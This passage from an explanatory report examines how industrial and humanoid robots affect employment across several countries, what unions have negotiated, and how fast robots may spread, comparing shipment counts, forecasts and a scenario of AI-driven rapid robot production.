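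Robot buyers were also doing better to begin with. Spanish firms that adopted robots early increased their staff by more than 50% between 1998 and 2016, while firms that never did cut theirs by more than 20%. Koch and colleagues attribute employment growth of only about 10% to the robots. When a robot maker's customer adds staff after a purchase, it is therefore mostly because growing companies buy robots.

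Although these firms added workers, displacement shows up in the number of workers per unit of output. The Dutch firms produced 15% more with 4% more people, or about 10% fewer people per unit. The Spanish firms produced 20% to 25% more with 10% more people, or 8% to 12% fewer per unit. If sales hadn't grown, those firms would have needed about a tenth fewer workers.

When robots help a country's firms export more, the resulting job losses may not appear in that country's statistics, because the competitors that lose sales are abroad. In Spain, robots raised productivity only at firms that exported. In Germany, a large exporter of cars, robots in car plants produced nearly all the gain in service jobs. *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment* links the effect on jobs to a country's innovation system, the institutions that help its firms use new technology. Where the system is strong,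 firms gain foreign customers and replace fewer workers. Countries cannot all increase their net exports at once, because other countries must import the extra goods.

Japan's result also reflects the kind of progress the researchers measured. If a welding robot becomes cheaper in a plant where robots already do the welding, the plant's costs fall and no worker loses a task. Robots displace workers only when they take over new tasks. Japan adopted robots very early, so over four decades much of the saving probably came from tasks that robots already did. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, adds that Japan makes its own robots, so some of the jobs building them are also in Japan.

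Germany lost 1.7 factory jobs per robot, similar to the two to three lost in the United States. The countries differed mainly outside the factories, where German firms that serve other businesses hired, while American shops and builders near the robots cut jobs.

The effect of robots on jobs also depends on labour supply. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in other work that European countries adopted robots sooner largely because their populations were ageing faster. A plant that loses 4% of its staff to retirement each year can shrink by 15% in four years without dismissing anyone. In a country where many young people want factory work, the same reduction leaves more of them unemployed.

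### Who loses and who gains

Robots have mostly hurt workers in routine manual jobs. In the United States, the job losses were among machinists, assemblers, welders and material handlers. Men lost more jobs than women, mainly in factories, while women's losses were mainly elsewhere. Wages fell for the bottom third of earners and for all but the best-paid workers without a college degree. Even people with master's degrees or doctorates did not gain.

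The gains and losses are easier to see in the Netherlands, where Acemoglu and colleagues could follow individual workers. After a firm adopted robots, hourly wages fell by 5.4% for workers in routine manual jobs and rose by 3.4% for its other workers. About half of this comes from differences between the people these firms employ. When the researchers compared each worker only with their own past wages, the loss was 1% and the gain 1.5%.

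The effects of robots on workers of different ages vary by country. German factory workers in areas with many robots were more likely to stay at their plant than similar workers elsewhere, usually in a new and better-paid occupation. The plants adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead. More young people went to university and fewer into apprenticeships. Older workers who had to leave their plant or industry saw their earnings fall and didn't easily recover.

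Chinese workers had less protection. Losses were concentrated among the less educated, and were larger for men and for prime-age and older workers. Hourly earnings fell by 8%, and people who kept working put in 8% more hours, so they worked about a month more each year for roughly the same income. *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022), an earlier version of the study, also finds that exposed workers took more technical training, retired earlier and borrowed 10% more, which kept their households' spending steady.

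Regional job figures can miss some of the people who lose work because of robots. In an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Giuntella says that fewer migrants move to the parts of China with more robots. A villager who never moves to a city for factory work isn't counted in that city's job losses.

Some of the gains from robots are in safety rather than pay. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Robots as guardians*, estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure in China prevents 0.0133 workplace deaths a year per thousand people, which would be a 38% fall from the average of 0.0351. The estimated fall in accidents, 82% of the average, seems too large to take literally, but one would expect fewer injuries when robots take over pressing, welding and painting.

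### What unions and employers have agreed

In German regions with stronger unions, one more robot per thousand workers cut factory employment by 0.26%, compared with 0.75% where unions were weaker. Robots also raised existing workers' chances of staying at their workplace by about twice as much in the more unionised regions. Dauth and colleagues point to works councils as a possible explanation. These elected employee bodies can negotiate exceptions to pay agreements to prevent mass layoffs. This protection did not appear to come at young people's expense, since hiring of new entrants also fell less in the more unionised regions. The two employment estimates are imprecise, though, and the regions may differ in other ways.

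Elsewhere, unions have mostly bargained over technology one contract at a time. In 2023, the union for hotel and restaurant workers in Las Vegas won contracts that require employers to give advance notice of new technology and to pay workers whose jobs it eliminates $2,000 per year of service. A worker with ten years' service would get $20,000, about what it costs to own a Digit humanoid robot for three months. The payment helps the worker but is unlikely to stop an employer who expects the robot to pay off.

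Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024, partly over automation, and their next contract lets ports add semi-automated cranes only if they also hire people. This protects jobs directly but reduces the savings that would have made the ports cheaper to use. In January 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea said that no humanoid robot could enter its plants without an agreement, so bargaining over robots that learn their tasks has begun before most of them have arrived.

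### Do these results apply to learned robots?

Robots with learned policies could displace more people than industrial arms did, partly because they may also automate the jobs that displaced workers move into. When German factories shrank, cleaning companies were among the service firms that hired, and cleaning is one of the jobs that makers of general-purpose robots want to automate. A factory worker who becomes a cleaner gains little if a robot takes over that job five years later.

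The second reason is that an expensive robot can displace people without making anything much cheaper. In the formula above, a firm whose robots save 30% on the automated tasks ends up with 1% more staff. If the robots save only 5%, the firm ends up with 8% fewer staff, because its prices barely fall and it gains few new customers. Agility's Digit saves a third of the wage if it works two shifts at a person's pace, and nothing if it works at half that pace. Many early learned robots will probably fall between those two cases. Employers would still buy a robot that saves 5%, so workers could lose jobs even where the savings are small.

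Humanoid robots seem to displace fewer workers than industrial robots, at least for now. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that an industrial robot does the work of three people, while JPMorgan estimates that a humanoid does the work of half a person. Scaling down the estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per industrial robot in proportion gives a little over half a job per humanoid. At that rate, the 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 would have displaced fewer than 4,000 people worldwide even if all of them had been working, and most weren't. The effect will grow as the robots get faster.

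Robots trained with machine learning are also arriving in workplaces that are short of staff. A warehouse that loses a quarter of its workers every year can automate for a long time before it lays anyone off. The harm then falls on people who would have applied for those jobs, as it did on young Germans, and is easy to overlook because no current worker is dismissed.

Flexible robots might also spread the benefits more widely. Spanish robot buyers were mostly larger and more productive firms, but a small company that can rent a robot and teach it a task may be able to keep up with them. Once every firm in an industry has robots, though, none can grow by taking customers from the others, so early adopters' job gains are a poor forecast for the whole industry. The industry-wide calculation applies instead, and it gives a 7% loss of employment where the single firm gained 1%.

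The outlook for jobs differs between the three sectors because lower costs bring in more work in some than in others. A factory that exports can sell much more when its costs fall, so it has the best chance of keeping its workforce. A restaurant that cuts its prices mostly draws customers from nearby restaurants, which then need fewer cooks. A Japanese nursing home can't cut its prices or take in many more residents, so lower costs won't bring it extra work, but it often has vacancies that a robot could cover.

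## Estimating how fast robots will spread

In the past, robots that could do a job safely and for less than a worker's wage still took decades to reach the workplaces that could use them. General Motors began using the first industrial robot, an arm called Unimate that handled hot metal castings, at a New Jersey plant in 1961. Unimation, which made the arm, did not earn a profit until 1975.

### The record since 1961

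The IFR's historical figures show how the number of industrial robots in use has grown.

| Year | Robots in use worldwide | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 3,000 | – |
| 1983 | 66,000 | 36% |
| 2003 | 800,000 | 13% |
| 2025 | 5 million | 9% |

The number of industrial robots grew by more than 30% a year only when there were very few of them. The world total more than doubled in the last seven years, which takes growth of at least 10% a year, a little above the average since 2003.

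Yearly robot installations rose from 254,000 in 2015 to 603,000 in 2025, or about 9% a year (Popa, 2026, *Europe is moving ahead more slowly*), but growth varied widely by place and year. Nearly all the growth in 2025 came from China. Factories elsewhere installed about 249,000 robots, against roughly 247,000 the year before. Chinese food and drink makers bought 86% more robots in 2024 and then 37% fewer in 2025, so a forecast for that sector based on either year alone would have been badly wrong.

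Most American and European firms still had no robots in 2018, almost sixty years after Unimate, the first industrial robot. The US Census Bureau found that about 2% of American firms used robots between 2016 and 2018. About 9% of manufacturers did, but those firms employed around 45% of manufacturing workers. The EU's Eurostat found that 7% of firms with ten or more staff used robots in 2018. The share was 25% among large firms and 5% among small ones.

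Milking robots are the closest precedent for robots in elder care, because they handle living bodies. They have to find a cow's four teats, clean them and attach the cups, even though the cow may shift or kick. A Dutch farm installed the first commercial one in 1992. By about 2020, robots milked almost half of Norway's cows. Around a quarter of Dutch dairy farms had them, but only a few per cent of American ones did.

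Farmers in all three countries can buy the same machines, so the gap comes mostly from how they farm. One robot milks about 60 cows, which suits a Norwegian family farm where labour is expensive and the owner would otherwise milk twice a day. An American dairy with 3,000 cows would need about 50 robots, and it can instead hire workers to run a conventional milking parlour around the clock. According to the IFR, suppliers sold 6% fewer agricultural robots in 2024, mainly because demand for cultivation and milking machines weakened.

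Milking robots also have two advantages that a care robot would lack. Cows walk to the machine at all hours, which keeps it busy, and farmers can sell a cow whose udder doesn't suit it. Even so, the robots took nearly thirty years to reach half the cows in one of the countries most favourable to them.

### What sets the pace

Existing equipment slows the adoption of new equipment. The number of industrial robots in use rose by about 410,000 in 2025 while factories installed 603,000, so roughly 190,000 of the new ones replaced worn-out machines. A robot arm lasts about 12 years, and a plant usually changes its equipment when it changes its product. A factory that bought welding robots in 2024 has little reason to look at alternatives before the mid-2030s. Electric motors supplied 5% of American factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took until 1919 to supply more than half, partly because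 owners kept the steam engines they had already paid for.

Customers who rent robots avoid the purchase price, but the maker then has to borrow to cover it. 凤凰网's *人形机器人的第一份公账* (2026) reports that Agility wants to fund its rental fleet with debt at under 10% interest, and that its finance chief cited access to lenders as one reason for going public. Lenders usually want something they can resell if a borrower defaults, and first-generation humanoids have no second-hand market.

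Then an engineer has to make the robot work at the site. Agility Robotics told a US Senate committee that, before modern AI, a skilled engineer needed many months to develop one new application. Large buyers can spread that effort over many sites. After buying the robot maker Kiva in 2012, Amazon could repeat the same installation in one warehouse after another, and it deployed more than a million robots over the next 13 years. That is an average of about 77,000 a year, twice as many as all American factories installed in 2025. A small manufacturer has only one site over which to spread the engineering cost. If learned policies cut those months to days, small firms would gain the most, and they are also the largest group of firms without robots.

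Makers need parts as well. Agility's Digit has almost 6,000, and American suppliers provide about 75% of them. Agility is adding sensors and safety computers to the next model, so the robot's parts cost will rise before it falls. 凤凰网 puts that cost at about $125,000 for the current model and $150,000 for the next.

Regulation and a lack of trust also slow adoption. A cautious buyer may wait until the standard for robots that balance is finished, or until another company has tried them. Amazon's pilots of Digit had ended by June, according to 凤凰网, although Agility hopes to resume them with its next model. 凤凰网 suggests that humanoids have little to offer in warehouses already redesigned around machines, and more in sites laid out for people. If so, the sites with the most experience of robots may not be the first to adopt humanoids.

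### Counting humanoids

Published counts of humanoid robots differ by tens of thousands, so a forecast depends on which one it starts from. Fortune (2026) reports the research firm Omdia's count for 2025, and CGTN (2026) reports IDC's. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three different totals for the first half of 2026.

| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
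|---|---|---|
| IFR | 7,000 | – |
| Omdia | 13,000 | – |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | 18,000 | Almost 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 |
| Chinese industry alliance | – | Over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone |

Counterpoint's total for 2026 passed 38,000 in September, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). That is 31,000 more than the IFR's 7,000, mostly because the two figures cover different years. The IFR's figure is for 2025, when Counterpoint counted 16,000. Growth therefore accounts for 22,000 of the gap, and different definitions account for the other 9,000.

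The main difference in definition is size. The IFR counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres. By IDC's count, only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids that China's AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size, and the best-selling model from Unitree, the other leading Chinese maker, stands about 130 centimetres tall. The IFR also leaves out consumer and military humanoids, Reuters notes. It describes the humanoids it counts as intended for uses other than research and entertainment, although research institutions bought many of them. IDC's revenue figure also suggests that low-priced robots dominate the wider counts. Makers took in about $440 million from 18,000 humanoids, or some $24,000 each, an eighth of the price of a Digit.

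A robot's use matters more than its height for judging its effect on work. Counterpoint Research (2026) finds that over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and data collection. Another 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. Factories and warehouses together received about 4,000 humanoids in those six months. But TechNode (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses took more than 70% of shipments. Both figures can be right if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out for shows.

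### Forecasts and their record

The IFR expects installations of industrial robots to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, a rise of about 7% a year. It assumes that companies will keep moving production to high-wage countries, that labour shortages will continue, and that AI and simpler programming will make robots cheaper to install. If the robots last 12 years, about 6.7 million would be in use by the end of 2029.

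The federation's earlier forecasts suggest how large its errors are likely to be. In 2018 it forecast about 630,000 installations for 2021, about 20% more than the roughly 520,000 that factories installed. In 2025 it forecast 575,000 for that year, about 5% fewer than the actual 603,000. Errors of that size would hardly change a buyer's plans, partly because the industry is old and grows steadily.

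Forecasts for humanoids are much less certain, and the main ones assume growth that industrial robots have never sustained.

| Forecaster | 2026 | 2030 | Yearly growth this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 90,000 | 1.2 million | 91% |
| TechNode's report | 60,000 | 500,000 | 70% |
| IDC | – | Over 510,000 | 95%, from 18,000 in 2025 |

Reuters reported the Bank of America figures. IDC (2026) bases its figures on better hardware, more useful applications and new business models. If Bank of America is right, the number of humanoids shipped in 2030 will exceed the number of industrial robots the IFR expects for 2029.

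Its forecast for 2026 already looks too high. On Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship 52,000 humanoids in the last three months of the year to meet it, more than three times as many as in the previous three. Morgan Stanley's first forecast was too low. In January it expected Chinese makers to ship 14,000 in 2026, and by June it had raised that to 28,000 and then 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports that IDC's count for the first half of the year was 432% higher than a year earlier.

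Robot makers' targets have also been both too high and too low. Early in 2025, Elon Musk spoke of building about 10,000 Optimus robots that year, but Omdia counted a few hundred or fewer for Tesla. UBTECH raised its 2026 target for its main industrial humanoid from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

Forecasters have done worse at predicting how robots would be used than how many would be installed. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that cumulative installations would pass 100,000 by 2027, with logistics, manufacturing and car making taking 72% of that year's installations. At the present rate of 16,000 a quarter, the total will reach 100,000 by the middle of 2027. But factories and warehouses took 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple within about a year to match the forecast.

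Estimates of market value deserve even less weight. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) cites a projection by the bank RBC of a $9 trillion "total addressable market" by 2050. Sales would have to grow 49% a year for 25 years to reach that from $440 million. An addressable market is what customers might spend if robots could do all the work in question, so it is an upper limit and gives little indication of timing.

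Agility's plan is more concrete. Crowe reports that the company's filing projects about 800 robots in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. The venture firm Dynamo describes these as robots "deployed and operating" in each year, so the figures count robots in service, not yearly sales. The fleet would slightly more than double every year until 2030 and then grow by up to 29% a year. Since Agility expects a robot to last five years, a fleet of 25,000 would need about 5,000 new robots a year to stay the same size.

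The target for 2027 is already in doubt. In its filing, Agility planned to launch the next Digit at the end of 2026, but in October it told investors that early customers would get it in the first half of 2027 and others in late 2027 or early 2028. Its 1,000-robot order runs over four years, and the customer takes each batch only after Digit can do another task at an agreed speed. The finance chief also showed investors projected earnings for fleets of 2,500 and 10,000 robots, but said these had "no deployment date attached". Digit's range of skills could also limit sales. Sacra estimates that moving totes, stacking pallets and sorting returns take about 25% of labour hours in American distribution centres, so Digit will need other skills to compete for the rest.

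Asséo and his co-author, François Candelon, forecast when robots will reach each setting, not how many there will be. They think cleaning and inspection robots are already in use at scale, and expect robots to handle parts on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and give general help at home in 10 to 15. The order is convincing, but the dates are harder to use because Asséo and Candelon don't say what share of factories or shops would have robots by then. Their dates imply that robots in a care home might carry supplies along the corridors by about 2031 but would not give general help in residents' rooms until 2036 or later.

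### A worked example

A growth rate is easier to judge against a definite goal, such as having robots do the work of 1% of American factory workers, or about 126,000 of 12.6 million people. At JPMorgan's ratio of two humanoids per worker, that would take 252,000 robots. At the 2025 rate, American factories would take six and a half years to buy that many industrial robots of all kinds.

The starting point has to be a guess. If makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026, 13% of them go to manufacturing, and the United States gets the same 6% share as it does of industrial robots, then American factories are receiving about 400 a year. The example assumes a more generous 1,000 in the first year, 2027. If each robot lasts five years, the number in service after n years (for n of five or more) is

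robots in service = S × (1 + g)ⁿ × (1 − (1 + g)⁻⁵) ÷ g

where S is the first year's shipments and g is their yearly growth. At 50% growth, about 225,000 robots are in service after 12 years, and the total passes 252,000 early in the thirteenth. The table rounds to the nearest year.

| Assumptions | 25% growth | 50% growth | 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 robots in the first year, two per worker | 20 years | 12 years | 8 years |
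| 1,000 in the first year, one per worker | 17 years | 11 years | 7 years |
| 10,000 in the first year, two per worker | 10 years | 7 years | 5 years |

The middle row applies if robots work as fast as a person, or half as fast but for two shifts. Either change saves only one to three years, much less than a higher growth rate does. Raising the goal from 1% of workers to 10% would add ten years at 25% growth but little more than three at 100%.

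The realistic column depends on the precedent humanoids follow. Banks and research firms expect humanoid shipments to grow by 70% to 95% a year until 2030, which is close to the last column. If humanoids grow at 36% a year, as industrial robots did between 1973 and 1983, they will take about 15 years to reach 1%, around 2042. In the last column, American factories would have to install 128,000 humanoids in the eighth year, more than three times the number of industrial robots they installed in 2025. They would also need a matching number of people who know how to set them up.

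### The case for a much faster spread

In the table, the supply of engineers, factories and money eventually limits growth. The research group Forethought argues in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that advanced AI could remove those limits. AI would first direct human workers and speed up research, so that existing factories produce much more. Robots would then do the physical work, including building more robots and the factories that make them. In a final, more speculative stage, very small machines would take over the building. Forethought thinks the number of robots could at first double in about a year, then faster as makers gain experience.

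A rough calculation shows why this is possible in principle. Suppose the whole $200,000 price of a Digit paid for labour at $40 an hour, counting everyone from the copper miner to the final assembler. One robot would then take 5,000 hours of human work to make. A robot that works 8,000 hours a year at half a person's pace does 4,000 hours of human work, so it could make a copy of itself in 15 months. A $25,000 robot working at a person's full pace would need less than a month.

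Some recent evidence supports the optimists. Asséo and Candelon describe a humanoid that ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds this August, compared with a winning time of 21.5 seconds at the same event a year earlier. UBTECH already uses its own robots in the plant that builds them, and Tesla and Figure plan to do the same. Manufacturers have also doubled production year after year in the past, when a government paid for it. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944.

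The most serious objection is that the calculation counts every hour as work a robot could do. If people still had to do a tenth of the hours, the same number of people could support at most ten times as much production, however many robots there were. Growth would then stall until robots learned the remaining tasks, which are likely to be the hard ones, such as repairing an unfamiliar machine by feel. The sprinter's abilities were similarly uneven, since it could run but couldn't stop and crashed into a padded barrier. A robot's price also includes materials, energy and existing machinery, and more labour doesn't immediately produce more of these because a new mine or chip factory takes years to build.

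Supporters of Forethought's view can reasonably answer some of these objections. AI that is good at engineering could design robots that need fewer scarce parts, and investors would pay for mines and chip factories if the returns were high enough. New factories also avoid the wait for old equipment to wear out, which slowed the spread of electric motors.

Testing limits the spread of robots less than it seems to, because a large fleet collects the necessary hours quickly. One robot would need to run for 340 years to prove its safety, but 10,000 robots would log the same hours in less than two weeks. The difficulty is operating those 10,000 robots safely before the evidence exists.

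Even if production were fast, robots would spread faster in some sectors than in others. Very cheap robots would solve part of the problem for restaurants, because a $25,000 machine wastes little money when it stands idle all afternoon. Low prices would help less in care homes, where residents have to consent to each lift, or in countries whose governments limit what robots may do.

For decisions over the next five years, the growth table is the better guide, because robots still do very little of the work of making robots. Forethought's scenario matters more for the 2030s. An early sign of it would be a fall in the human hours needed to build each new robot, including hours worked at suppliers. If those hours halve every year while production rises, the forecasts based on industrial robots will be far too slow.
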